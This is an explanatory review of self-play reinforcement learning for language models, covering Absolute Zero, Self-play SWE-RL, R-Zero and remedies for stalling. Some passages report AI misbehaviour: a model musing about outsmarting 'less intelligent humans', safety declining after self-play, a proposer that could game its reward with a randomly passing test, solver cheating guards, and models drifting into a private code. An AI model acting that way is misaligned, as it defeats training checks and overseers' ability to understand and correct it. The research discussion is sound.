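Large mixtures also make it hard to see whether a model has learned a new method or become better at using an old one. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming tasks designed to separate the two. One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the row of coloured marks each one carries. The researchers invented a small programming language for these factories, so no model could have seen programs in it before. The language has only two working parts. One removes the mark at the front of the row and sends the robot on according to that mark's colour, and the other adds a mark at the end.

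In one family of tasks, the factory must accept every row that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted each of 100 test problems 128 times and never solved one. Given those 12,800 failures, its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000. This is much stronger evidence of a missing ability than the scores in the puzzle studies, where the models could already solve some problems occasionally.

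Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt ever earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. The model improved for about 100 steps, then stopped improving while it still solved almost no problem completely. At that point, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved every test problem. The partial credit had brought the model close enough to find an occasional complete solution, which the strict reward could then reinforce.

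In Manufactoria-PREPEND, a harder family of problems, partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never solved a problem. The reward alone wasn't enough to lead the model to a working method for these tasks.

Sun and colleagues tested how far a new ability carries over by training the same model to write programs that predict the position of a ball bouncing inside a polygon at a given moment. Training covered six variations at the easiest setting, such as a rotating container, a moving container or several balls. The model then solved 70–85% of new problems of the same kind, 50–75% at the next level of difficulty, 15–50% at the level after that, and fewer than 10% at the hardest. It could also combine skills it had practised separately. For example, its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on problems with a container that both moved and rotated.

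But it remained close to zero on problems that needed a different idea, such as finding starting conditions under which the ball repeats the same path forever. The researchers point out that combining two variations in a program mostly means joining two pieces of code. Combining skills may be harder in mathematics, where models in their earlier work did it much less well.

The choice of preparatory tasks also matters. The researchers tried replacing the partial-credit stage of the pattern task with easier families of Manufactoria problems. After training on tasks about matching more complex colour patterns, the model mastered the target task almost completely. It made little progress after training on tasks that treat the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting numbers, although these were about as hard as the pattern-matching tasks. A good preparatory task has to be easier than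 the target task and share its structure, and for many hard tasks a developer may not know of one.

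## How can a model set and check its own tasks?

A developer who doesn't know which tasks would prepare a model for a harder one can let the model choose. Zhao and colleagues did this in May 2025 with the Absolute Zero Reasoner. One language model proposes tasks or solves them, depending on its prompt, and a Python interpreter checks its work in both roles. Researchers call such training *self-play*, after programs like AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The interpreter determines which answers are right, much as the rules of chess determine who has won.

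### Three exercises from one program

The proposer writes a short program and an input for it. Suppose it writes the program below with the input [4, 3, 6, 1]. (The example is invented, but the checks are the ones the system uses.)

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total = total + n
        else:
            total = total * 2
    return total
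```

The program adds 4, doubles the total to 8 because 3 is odd, adds 6 to get 14, and doubles again to 28 because 1 is odd. The proposer doesn't have to work this out, because Python runs the program and returns 28. Hiding the output, the input or the program gives three different exercises.

| Exercise | The solver sees | The solver must supply | Python's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | the program and [4, 3, 6, 1] | the output | the answer equals 28 |
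| Abduction | the program and 28 | an input | the program returns 28 for that input |
| Induction | a few inputs with their outputs, and a short message | a program | it gives the right output for every input, including hidden ones |

In deduction, the solver has to trace the program without running it. The check compares values rather than text, so the order in which a set's elements are written doesn't matter.

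In abduction, more than one input may be correct. In this example, [14, 1] and [28] both give 28, but finding [28] takes no search. The check has to accept both, so an exercise with a shortcut like this quickly becomes too easy.

For induction, the proposer receives a program it wrote earlier and adds new inputs and a message describing the program. The solver sees only half of the inputs. Suppose the solver learns that [2, 6] gives 8 and [10, 3] gives 20, with the message "odd and even numbers change a running total in different ways". It might write a program that adds up the even numbers and doubles the sum if the list contains an odd one. This program fits both examples, but for the hidden input [5, 4] it returns 8 while the original returns 4, so the answer fails.

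### Which proposals count

A proposed program and input must pass three tests before they become an exercise:

- The program runs without an error and returns something.
- It avoids 15 barred modules and functions. Some, such as `subprocess`, could interfere with the computer, and others, such as `random` and `time`, make results vary.
- It returns the same result when Python runs it a second time.

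Two runs can't prove that a program always behaves the same way. For example, Python's built-in hash of a piece of text stays constant within one process but normally changes in the next. The published test calls the function twice in the same process, so it could accept a program that uses this hash. A solver that traced the program correctly might then lose the reward.

The tests also don't measure whether an exercise is worth doing. For example, a program that ignores its input and returns 0 passes all three. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) suggests the tests are still essential, because removing the filter on proposed tasks in its experiments made self-play collapse irreversibly, whatever the reward.

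Every valid exercise goes into a buffer, even if the proposer gets no reward for it. The buffer starts with one program, which returns its input unchanged, and the untrained model adds a first set of its own. Each later request for a deduction or abduction exercise includes six randomly chosen examples from the buffer and an instruction to produce something different. The buffer also supplies the programs for induction, as well as extra exercises when the proposer produces too few valid ones.

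Zhao and colleagues describe several changes that didn't help. When they started the buffer with problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, coding scores rose sooner but levelled off at about the same level, and mathematics scores were lower. They also asked the proposer to build new programs out of old ones, which should have made the exercises steadily harder, but the model often just called the old program and returned its result. Deleting the comments from proposed programs hurt performance a lot, perhaps because the comments contain hints that make some very hard exercises solvable.

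### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each exercise eight times to estimate how hard it is. The proposer gets no reward if all the attempts succeed or all fail. Otherwise, its reward is 1 minus the success rate.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that this rewards tasks of "moderate difficulty" the most, but the formula gives its highest reward to an exercise that the solver gets right only once. The small number of attempts brings the two closer together. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's expected reward is

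(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

where the second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail. An exercise with a 1% chance of success usually looks impossible, so its expected reward is only 0.07. The expected reward peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26, so over many exercises the proposer does best with those that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the best value of p would fall to about 0.06.

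Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied the system independently in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They confirmed that the proposer's exercises get harder during training, but found that a reward that peaked at a success rate of one half lowered the final accuracy by 2%. That difference may not mean much, but it gives no reason to favor exercises with a success rate near one half.

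The solver scores 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the same role and type of exercise, whereas GRPO compares it with the scores of other answers to the same question. The solver can therefore still learn from an exercise that it always gets right. The proposer scores nothing for such exercises, to steer it towards harder ones.

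### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall gain in the table is the average of the gains in code and mathematics.

| Starting model | Code before | Code after | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 5.7 |
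| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 | 55.2 | 27.5 | 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained 15.2 points in mathematics without training on any outside problems. Among the Coder models, the overall gain grew with size. That growth came entirely from mathematics, since the gains in code were 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points from the smallest model to the largest. The largest model started with a lower mathematics score than the middle one. It is unlikely to have been worse at mathematics, so it probably lost points for unclear answers, as other base models did. Some of its 22.8-point gain in mathematics would then reflect ability it already had.

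When the starting model was the same, self-play beat training on some human-curated problem sets and lost to others. The headline comparison used different starting models. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model trained by self-play scored 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on curated problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used 57,000 problems and started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model. From that same general model, self-play reached 46.8, below Open-Reasoner-Zero's 48.6 but just above the 46.3 of SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained on 8,500 mathematics problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleRL-Zoo's training raised the overall score by 4.5 points and self-play raised it by 3.2. Self-play had its largest lead with the Coder model, where it scored 50.4 and two versions trained on 22,000 curated programming problems scored 42.4 and 44.3.

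Zhao and colleagues also report that six models trained on curated programming problems improved by an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, far less than their own models did. Four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 37.0, so they had less room to improve. The two that started from the Coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still much less than the 15.2 points gained by Zhao and colleagues' model.

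The self-trained Coder model scores only 2.1 points higher than the Instruct model in mathematics. The lead comes from five more correct answers on three small tests, the two AIME exams and AMC. On MATH 500, the Instruct model leads 76.4 to 72.6. Like the puzzle studies, this suggests that the training mostly brought a base model up to the level of an ordinary assistant. Using pass@k, Chae and colleagues similarly found that self-play improved results when the model had a few attempts at each problem, but that the untrained model did at least as well when given many attempts.

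### Which parts matter

To find out what each part contributes, Zhao and colleagues retrained the general 7-billion-parameter model with parts of the system missing.

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Deduction and abduction | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no past exercises | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
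| Only the solver's role trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

The proposer's reward is the most distinctive part of the method, but it adds only 1.4 of the 7.0 points. Without it, the model still sets its own exercises, and training on the answers alone gives the other 5.6. Showing the proposer past exercises matters more, probably because it makes the new ones more varied. All three types of exercise seem to help with mathematics. However, one more correct answer on an AIME exam moves the mathematics average by over half a point, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

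### A worrying line of reasoning

Zhao and colleagues report that the Llama model sometimes produced alarming reasoning during training. In their example, which they call an "uh-oh moment", the model wrote, while designing a task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The proposer may only have been restating its assignment in an odd way, because the researchers had prompted it to write an exercise that is hard for a "test subject" and had described the exercise as an IQ test. They still conclude that such systems need human oversight.

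*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that this training affects safety. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen models from the project with standard sets of harmful requests, and all four gave unsafe answers more often after self-play. When they repeated the training for 200 steps and tested the model every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Because they compared each model only with the same model before self-play, the results can't show whether the self-set exercises caused the decline or whether reinforcement learning on ordinary programming problems would have done the same.

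### What "zero data" leaves out

The name Absolute Zero means that this stage of training uses no outside questions or answers. The Qwen and Llama models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. People also chose Python, the three types of exercise and the barred modules. In the proposer's prompt, they asked for "deep algorithmic reasoning" and suggested trees, graphs and dynamic programming. The model proposes each exercise, but only within a range that people designed to be useful for reasoning.

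Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* that such a system can't learn anything beyond what the model already knows and what its environment can show it. They imagine a person who can learn only by interacting with a Python interpreter. That person could master every detail of the language but would never discover how real software projects work, because the rules of Python don't contain that knowledge. They therefore give the model real projects to explore.

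### Breaking and repairing software

Self-play SWE-RL starts with collections of source code that are ready to run. It receives no bug reports or instructions for running the tests, so the proposer has to work out how to test each project. The proposer then breaks the code on purpose, and the solver repairs it.

Suppose the project is an online shop. The proposer deletes the function that applies vouchers from one file and the function that calculates delivery charges from another, leaving the rest of the shop running. Several tests now fail, and the proposer removes them, which hides the damage. The solver receives the broken project along with the removed tests, which show what the code should do. The solver earns a reward of 1 if its repair passes all the relevant tests and −1 otherwise.

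Before the solver sees the task, a program checks that the tests passed in the original project, that enough of them fail after the damage, and that removing tests hides some of the failures. It also restores one damaged file at a time. If restoring the voucher file doesn't make any failing test pass, that damage was irrelevant and the task is invalid.

To prevent simple cheating, the system restores the original test files before scoring, so the solver can't pass by editing them, and deletes the project's version history, where the solver could have looked up the missing code. It also turns some failed repairs into new tasks, because the bugs in a half-repaired program are more like the mistakes programmers make than large pieces of missing code are.

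The proposer's reward is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8. A valid bug that the solver always or never repairs therefore earns a reward of −0.8. An invalid bug earns −1. The rescaling doesn't change which difficulty gives the highest average reward. Wei and colleagues put the best success rate at around 0.2 with eight attempts, close to the exact value of 0.26 derived above.

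The researchers started from a 32-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model that hadn't yet been trained with reinforcement learning. After 150 training steps, its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. They report a standard error of about two points on the first test, so the gain there is well beyond chance.

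For comparison, they trained the same model on the same projects with human-written problem descriptions and tests. Self-play scored higher throughout training, though a longer run might have ended differently. This result is stronger than Absolute Zero's because both runs had the same starting model and settings. The solver had practised only with tests as its instructions, but what it learned about repairing code carried over to benchmarks that describe problems in ordinary English.

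As with Absolute Zero, rewarding the proposer for suitable difficulty made little difference. A reward based only on whether the bug was valid worked almost as well. Human instructions about what kind of bug to create had a clearer effect. When the prompt just asked for bugs, the proposer settled on trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned least. The best results came from telling the proposer to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past improvements.

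A model that kept creating new bugs also did better than one that trained only on bugs saved from earlier self-play. This comparison can't show whether the new bugs, the practice at creating them, or both helped, because the model trained on saved bugs had neither.

### When execution isn't enough

Running code gives a definite result, but the proposer may have written the test that determines it. Wei and colleagues describe how a capable enough proposer could write a test that passes at random about a quarter of the time, whatever the solver does. The proposer would then earn close to its maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. Requiring the same result on every run wouldn't prevent this, because the test could base its result on the text of the solver's code, which differs between attempts. The problem is theoretical, and they suspect that a model without information about how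 its training works might never find this strategy.

Even honestly written tests cover only some of what a program should do. A repaired voucher function could pass every test and still let customers use the same voucher twice. *SWE-Growth* (2026), which describes another self-play system for software repair, warns that passing tests doesn't guarantee a correct or secure repair and recommends human review.

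Execution can check tasks in software environments as well as programs and bug repairs. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer carries out a series of actions in a software environment and then turns them into a task. The environment's final state becomes the reference outcome, which the proposer has already shown can be reached. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter model trained through this self-play, without human-written tasks, scored 59.67 for completed tasks, compared with 62.65 after training on human-written tasks.

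All these systems need an environment that returns the outcome of an action. No interpreter can run a tiramisu recipe to check whether the cream sets. A proposer could invent new word limits and write code to check them, but these would only be more countable constraints, with the weaknesses already described. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) reports that most self-play research stays with code and mathematics because they have automatic verifiers, and tries the method on detecting false statements instead. Other researchers replace the executor with a language model's judgement or with agreement among the solver's own answers, but neither guarantees that an answer is right.

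Language was a problem even in the software system, where Wei and colleagues left written bug descriptions out of the training because they had no reliable way to score them automatically. They also doubt that extended self-play could teach a model to communicate well with people. Two copies of a model that only need to understand each other can develop a private code that works better for them than English.

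Their other example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The optimal play is to accept any amount above zero, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair. A model that had practised only against itself could play the game perfectly and still misjudge how a person would respond. Wei and colleagues therefore advise against using self-play to improve a model's language unless human language remains part of the training, although they haven't tested this.

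## Why do self-proposed tasks stop teaching the model?

Self-play needs an answer to every task the proposer writes, and Python can supply one only when the task is a program. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write mathematics problems in ordinary English, so it takes the answers from the solver instead. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. Scores rose for a few rounds and then fell. Other groups have since found several possible reasons, including wrong answer keys.

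### The vote as an answer key

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. While the proposer trains, the solver's weights stay fixed. If p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers agree. It earns 1 for giving the most common answer and 0 for any other.

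*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one self-generated question: how many ways can the letters of MATHEMATICS be arranged so that no two vowels are adjacent? The seven consonants include two Ms and two Ts, so they have 1,260 different orders. Each order leaves eight gaps, counting the ends, and the four vowels can go in separate gaps in 840 ways, since two of them are As. The answer is 1,260 × 840, or 1,058,400. A solver that treats the two As as different gets twice that. Suppose, for illustration, that most of the ten answers make this mistake.

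| Answer | Mistake | Votes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,116,800 | treats the two As as different letters | 6 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 1,058,400 | none | 3 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 8,467,200 | ignores all repeated letters | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |

The proposer earns 0.8 for this question before any penalty, and the question passes the filter. If the solver's answers split the same way during training, the update makes the mistake more likely and the correct answer less likely.

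A vote works well when the wrong answers differ from one another. Had the seven wrong answers all been different, the three correct ones would have won. The vote fails when the solver keeps making the same mistake, which is the kind of mistake training most needs to correct. The filter helps somewhat by removing questions on which hardly any answers agree, since many of those are ambiguous. But it also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, and their labels are the most likely to be right.

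Some questions have no answer. One from the first iteration in *R-Diverse* was to find the smallest positive integer n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors. The vote still produces a label if enough of the solver's answers match.

### Labels get worse before scores do

Huang and colleagues tracked three sizes of Qwen3 base model on a set of mathematics tests. The table gives the average score after each iteration.

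| Model | Untrained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

Most of the gain came in the first iteration. The researchers conclude that larger models start to decline later, but they tested only three models, and the middle-sized one scored just 0.01 higher after its second iteration than after its first. All three were still well above their starting scores after four iterations. When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for five iterations, the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 42.9, losing almost all of its gain, while an 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 54.7 to 53.1.

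The labels had been getting worse from the start. VentureBeat reported that 79% of R-Zero's majority-vote labels were correct in the first iteration and 63% by the third, judged against a stronger model's answers. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found that accuracy in a similar system fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds, measured against answers that people had verified. *AERO* (2026) reports that majority voting was right only 35% of the time by its fifth round. That figure may be too low, because the reference answers came from DeepSeek-R1, which can also be wrong, and because no label can be correct for a question that has no answer.

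Harder questions explain some of this decline, but the solver's training matters too. *Learning What to Practice* tested solvers on the same round-five questions. A solver trained with a memory carried over from earlier rounds produced correct labels 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a solver trained without it.

It is less clear whether wrong labels cause the stall. The 4-billion-parameter R-Zero model improved through the third iteration, even though over a third of the labels were wrong by then. In *Learning What to Practice*, the plain version's score peaked at 69.5% in round three and was still 68.0% in round seven. A solver can evidently learn from partly wrong labels for some time, perhaps because much of the early gain comes from habits such as stating a clear answer.

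*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that wrong labels aren't the only cause. The researchers ran a simple self-play loop for 15 rounds and checked answers against the true ones rather than against a vote. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The main text calls this run R-Zero, but the appendix describes it as the researchers' own simpler loop and lists R-Zero's results separately. If the appendix is right, accuracy declined even with correct labels.

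### Questions that earn reward without teaching

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero's loop for five iterations, but rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote. Most of the change in the proposer's questions happened between the first and second iterations. The average agreement among the solver's answers rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8-billion-parameter one. By the end, only 6.4% of the larger proposer's questions had the medium level of agreement needed for training.

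So the proposer was mostly writing questions that its reward was meant to discourage. When a solver's answers to a question largely agree, the question is usually easy, although the answers also agree when the solver makes the same mistake every time.

The researchers trace the problem to a difference between language and games. In Go, the rules determine what happens after each move, so a player can only create a hard position by finding one that really is hard to play. Questions in English have no equivalent rules. If the solver interprets an ambiguous question one way in half of its answers and another way in the rest, the proposer gets the maximum reward, even though the solver may have done the mathematics correctly both ways. For example, one fourth-iteration question in *R-Diverse* asks for both a number of arrangements and a probability, so answers could disagree simply because they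 report different parts.

In practice, however, ambiguity seems to be a smaller problem than wrong answers from the proposer. GPT-4.1-mini classified about 90% of the usable questions from the final iteration as well posed, but its own answers matched the proposer's on only about 30% of them.

The questions could still teach a model that hadn't already practised on similar ones. Dineen and colleagues took the last set of questions from the 8-billion-parameter run, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on them. Its average over seven mathematics tests rose from 30.1 to 38.2. Base models gain from many kinds of reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show that the questions were especially good.

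### Old questions in new words

R-Zero penalizes repeated questions using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average after three iterations was 45.8 rather than 49.1. But Li and colleagues point out that the penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within the same batch, so a theme from an earlier iteration can return without penalty.

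The MATHEMATICS question appeared in three versions, beginning "Find the number of ways", "How many ways can you" and "How many ways are there". If the solver's usual wrong answer becomes the label, training on all three versions reinforces the mistake. Other questions change only the numbers. One asks for the smallest n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5 (the answer is 3), and another uses 5, 7 and 11 (the answer is 20). A third group changes the story. In one question a town paints ten houses in three colours, and in another a mayor chooses from ten colours for 20 houses. In both, neighbouring houses must have different colours.

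To detect such repeats, the researchers had a language model turn each question into a short Python function that solves it, replacing names such as "apples" with letters. A second model converted each function into a list of numbers, so that similar functions got similar lists. A question about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and motorcycles get almost the same list, because both require solving the same pair of equations. The functions can contain errors, since they only have to preserve the general method.

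GPT-4o also compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier iterations. It judged 71% of R-Zero's questions to be duplicates at first and 84% later. The absolute percentages are hard to interpret, because GPT-4o was instructed to treat questions as duplicates if they used the same technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Some increase is also expected, since each iteration adds more questions that a new one could match. But with the researchers' own method, the share fell from 59% to 53% even though its pool of earlier questions also grew, so the increase in R-Zero wasn't inevitable.

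Dineen and colleagues found that measures based on wording did not detect the early loss of variety. The overlap in wording between questions stayed flat throughout training, but the estimated number of distinct question types stopped growing after the second iteration.

### How much a new round adds

Wang and colleagues argue that self-play stops working when a new round contains little that wasn't in the previous round. They measure a quantity they call *learnable information gain*.

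To estimate it, they train a small language model, Pythia-160M, on all the questions and answers from the previous round. They then measure how badly it predicts each text x:

ℓ(x) = −(1 / number of tokens in x) × Σ log M(token | the tokens before it)

Here M is the small model's probability for each token. The value of ℓ is low for text that resembles the previous round and high for unfamiliar text. The gain for round t is

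Cₜ = average ℓ over round t − average ℓ over round t − 1

with the same small model used for both averages. Suppose the averages are 1.50 for the new round and 1.20 for the old one. The gain is 0.30. If the next comparison, with a newly trained small model, gives 1.21 and 1.20, the gain is only 0.01, and the proposer and solver are mostly repeating themselves.

If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the change in entropy. The divergence measures how far the new distribution of text has moved from the old one, and entropy measures how unpredictable each round's text is. When a loop's output becomes less varied, its entropy falls, so the gain can drop slightly below zero.

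The formula measures less than its name suggests. A round of random text would have a large gain because the small model couldn't predict it, and so would a round of new wrong answers. A low gain is therefore stronger evidence of repetitive practice than a high gain is of useful practice.

In the 15-round run described earlier, the gain reached zero in round three. The table shows results on 500 held-out problems, with eight solutions sampled for each.

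| Round | pass@1 | pass@8 | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to a kind of self-imitation. Once the solver trains mainly on text it could already produce, each update makes its usual solutions more common and its rarer correct ones even rarer. The fall in the number of distinct methods supports this explanation. The exact timing of the peak is less informative because rounds three and four differ by less than one point.

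The accuracy figures are oddly low, since the untrained model scores 68% on MATH-500 in the same paper's main comparison, well above this run's best. Answers in this run counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly, so part of the decline could reflect a change in how the model writes its answers. Such a change wouldn't obviously explain the loss of distinct methods, though, unless the solver began writing correct answers in a form that didn't match the reference.

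The researchers tracked this simple loop and five published methods for 15 rounds each. In all six runs, the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The next table gives the accuracy of three runs, with the best round in brackets. The rule in the last column ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

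| Method | Best | Round 15 | Stopped by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 41.6 | 47.2 |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 45.5 | 48.4 |

Averaged over all six, the information-gain rule gave 46.3, compared with 39.0 for the last round. A simpler method, stopping when accuracy on held-out problems had failed to improve for two rounds, did slightly better at 47.0. The main advantage of the information-gain rule is that it needs no held-out problems with known answers.

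### When Python supplies the answers

In Absolute Zero, where Python determines the answers, the proposer didn't converge on easy tasks. Chae and colleagues examined 800 of its deduction exercises from different points in training and found that the later ones were harder and drew longer answers.

Training on harder exercises didn't extend what the models could solve. When given many attempts, the untrained models did slightly better than the trained ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the results don't clearly show the loss in pass@8 that Wang and colleagues found. The tests covered only two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

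The models' choice of words also became more predictable during training, as often happens in reinforcement learning. This happened more slowly when the researchers trained only the solver role and not the proposer role. They suggest that training both roles puts twice the pressure on the same model. Self-play can therefore stop exploring even when the answers are correct and the tasks are getting harder.

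### Keeping the questions varied

R-Diverse penalises a new question if it is too similar to any single earlier question, and also if it is too similar on average to the whole collection. Both comparisons use the Python versions of the questions described above. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, so that the solver doesn't forget what it learned from them. The 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score rose in every iteration.

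| | Untrained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |

The later gains are fragile, though Li and colleagues describe the improvement as sustained. More than half of the rise between iterations three and five came from the two AIME exams, which have 30 problems each. Over the last four iterations, the AIME 2025 score went from 2.2 to 6.3 to 16.0, then fell to 11.0, while scores on MATH and GSM8K hardly changed. The extra training did little for reasoning outside mathematics, where the average on three general reasoning tests was 31.5 after iteration three and 31.4 after iteration five.

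Wang and colleagues' longer runs also suggest that R-Diverse raises peak performance but doesn't prevent the later decline. It peaked one round earlier than R-Zero, then lost 4.4 points by round 15, as much as R-Zero did.

Vocabulary dropout restricts the proposer's words rather than changing its reward. For each batch, it blocks a random 15% or 25% of the tokens the proposer could use, except those needed for the required format. Because the blocked set changes with each batch, the proposer can't rely on one phrasing or learn a fixed substitute for it. The aim is for the changes in wording to lead to different problems.

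With a quarter of the tokens blocked, the 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 43.8 on six mathematics tests after five iterations. Without blocking, it averaged 39.4, only half a point above the untrained model. But over four-fifths of the 4.4-point gain came from AMC and the two AIME exams, and the baseline's AMC score has a standard error of 7.7 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With the 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 15% of the tokens raised the average from 38.3 to 39.3, while blocking 25% lowered it to 36.5.

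More variety didn't make the answers more reliable. At 8 billion parameters, dropout doubled the number of usable questions with a correct stated answer, from 163 to 325, but their share of all usable questions fell from 32% to 23%. To measure the effect of the questions without the wrong answers, Dineen and colleagues repeated their experiment with confirmed answers and a fresh model. The model scored 41.3 with questions written with dropout and 38.2 with questions from the unmodified loop. This suggests that variety helps, although most of the difference came from two of the seven tests.

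ATRI, a method from Wang and colleagues, rewards novelty more directly. It gives more weight to questions and answers that the small model predicts badly, and it stops when the gain runs out. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, stopping helped more than weighting. The mathematics average was 50.2 with neither, 51.3 with weighting alone, 52.5 with stopping alone and 53.6 with both.

### Bringing in something from outside

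Once the model stopped improving, the researchers continued training it on questions from public mathematics collections, choosing unfamiliar ones that resembled questions it had been getting wrong. This added another 2.1 points. The model still produced and checked its own solutions, so what had changed was the questions.

They also give a mathematical version of Wei and colleagues' point about the limits of self-play: a model can't gain information about a skill by processing data it generated from what it already contains. The argument is sound about information, but it doesn't set a ceiling on performance, because self-play can make existing knowledge usable without adding to it. For example, the rules of chess contain everything needed to work out the best move, yet a player who knows only the rules plays badly and can improve a great deal by practising alone.

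SPICE, which Dineen and colleagues list among attempts to stabilise self-play, bases its questions on retrieved documents. If the solver can't see the document, the proposer knows something that the solver has to work out, and the answer comes from the document rather than the solver's own vote. The proposer can still misread the document or write an ambiguous question. A large document collection also provides subjects that a closed loop might never reach, but new subjects don't ensure that questions require new skills.

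Games don't need an answer key. SPIRAL trains a model through self-play on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the rules decide the winner. In Li and colleagues' comparison, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 47.0, while R-Zero reached 49.1 and Absolute Zero 46.4. On the three general reasoning tests, SPIRAL and R-Zero were almost level, at about 30. The comparison gives only SPIRAL's final score, so it can't show whether training on games keeps helping for longer. Reliable rules also don't guarantee useful practice, since a player can get good at one game by learning methods that work nowhere else.

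Of the remedies covered here, vocabulary dropout has the best evidence of improving more than mathematics. Dineen and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter solver on four benchmarks outside its training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Unmodified loop | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 37.5 | 44.8 | 55.0 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 41.2 | 60.8 | 65.8 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level questions | 27.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
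| WinoGrande, resolving ambiguous pronouns | 66.1 | 69.1 | 64.6 |

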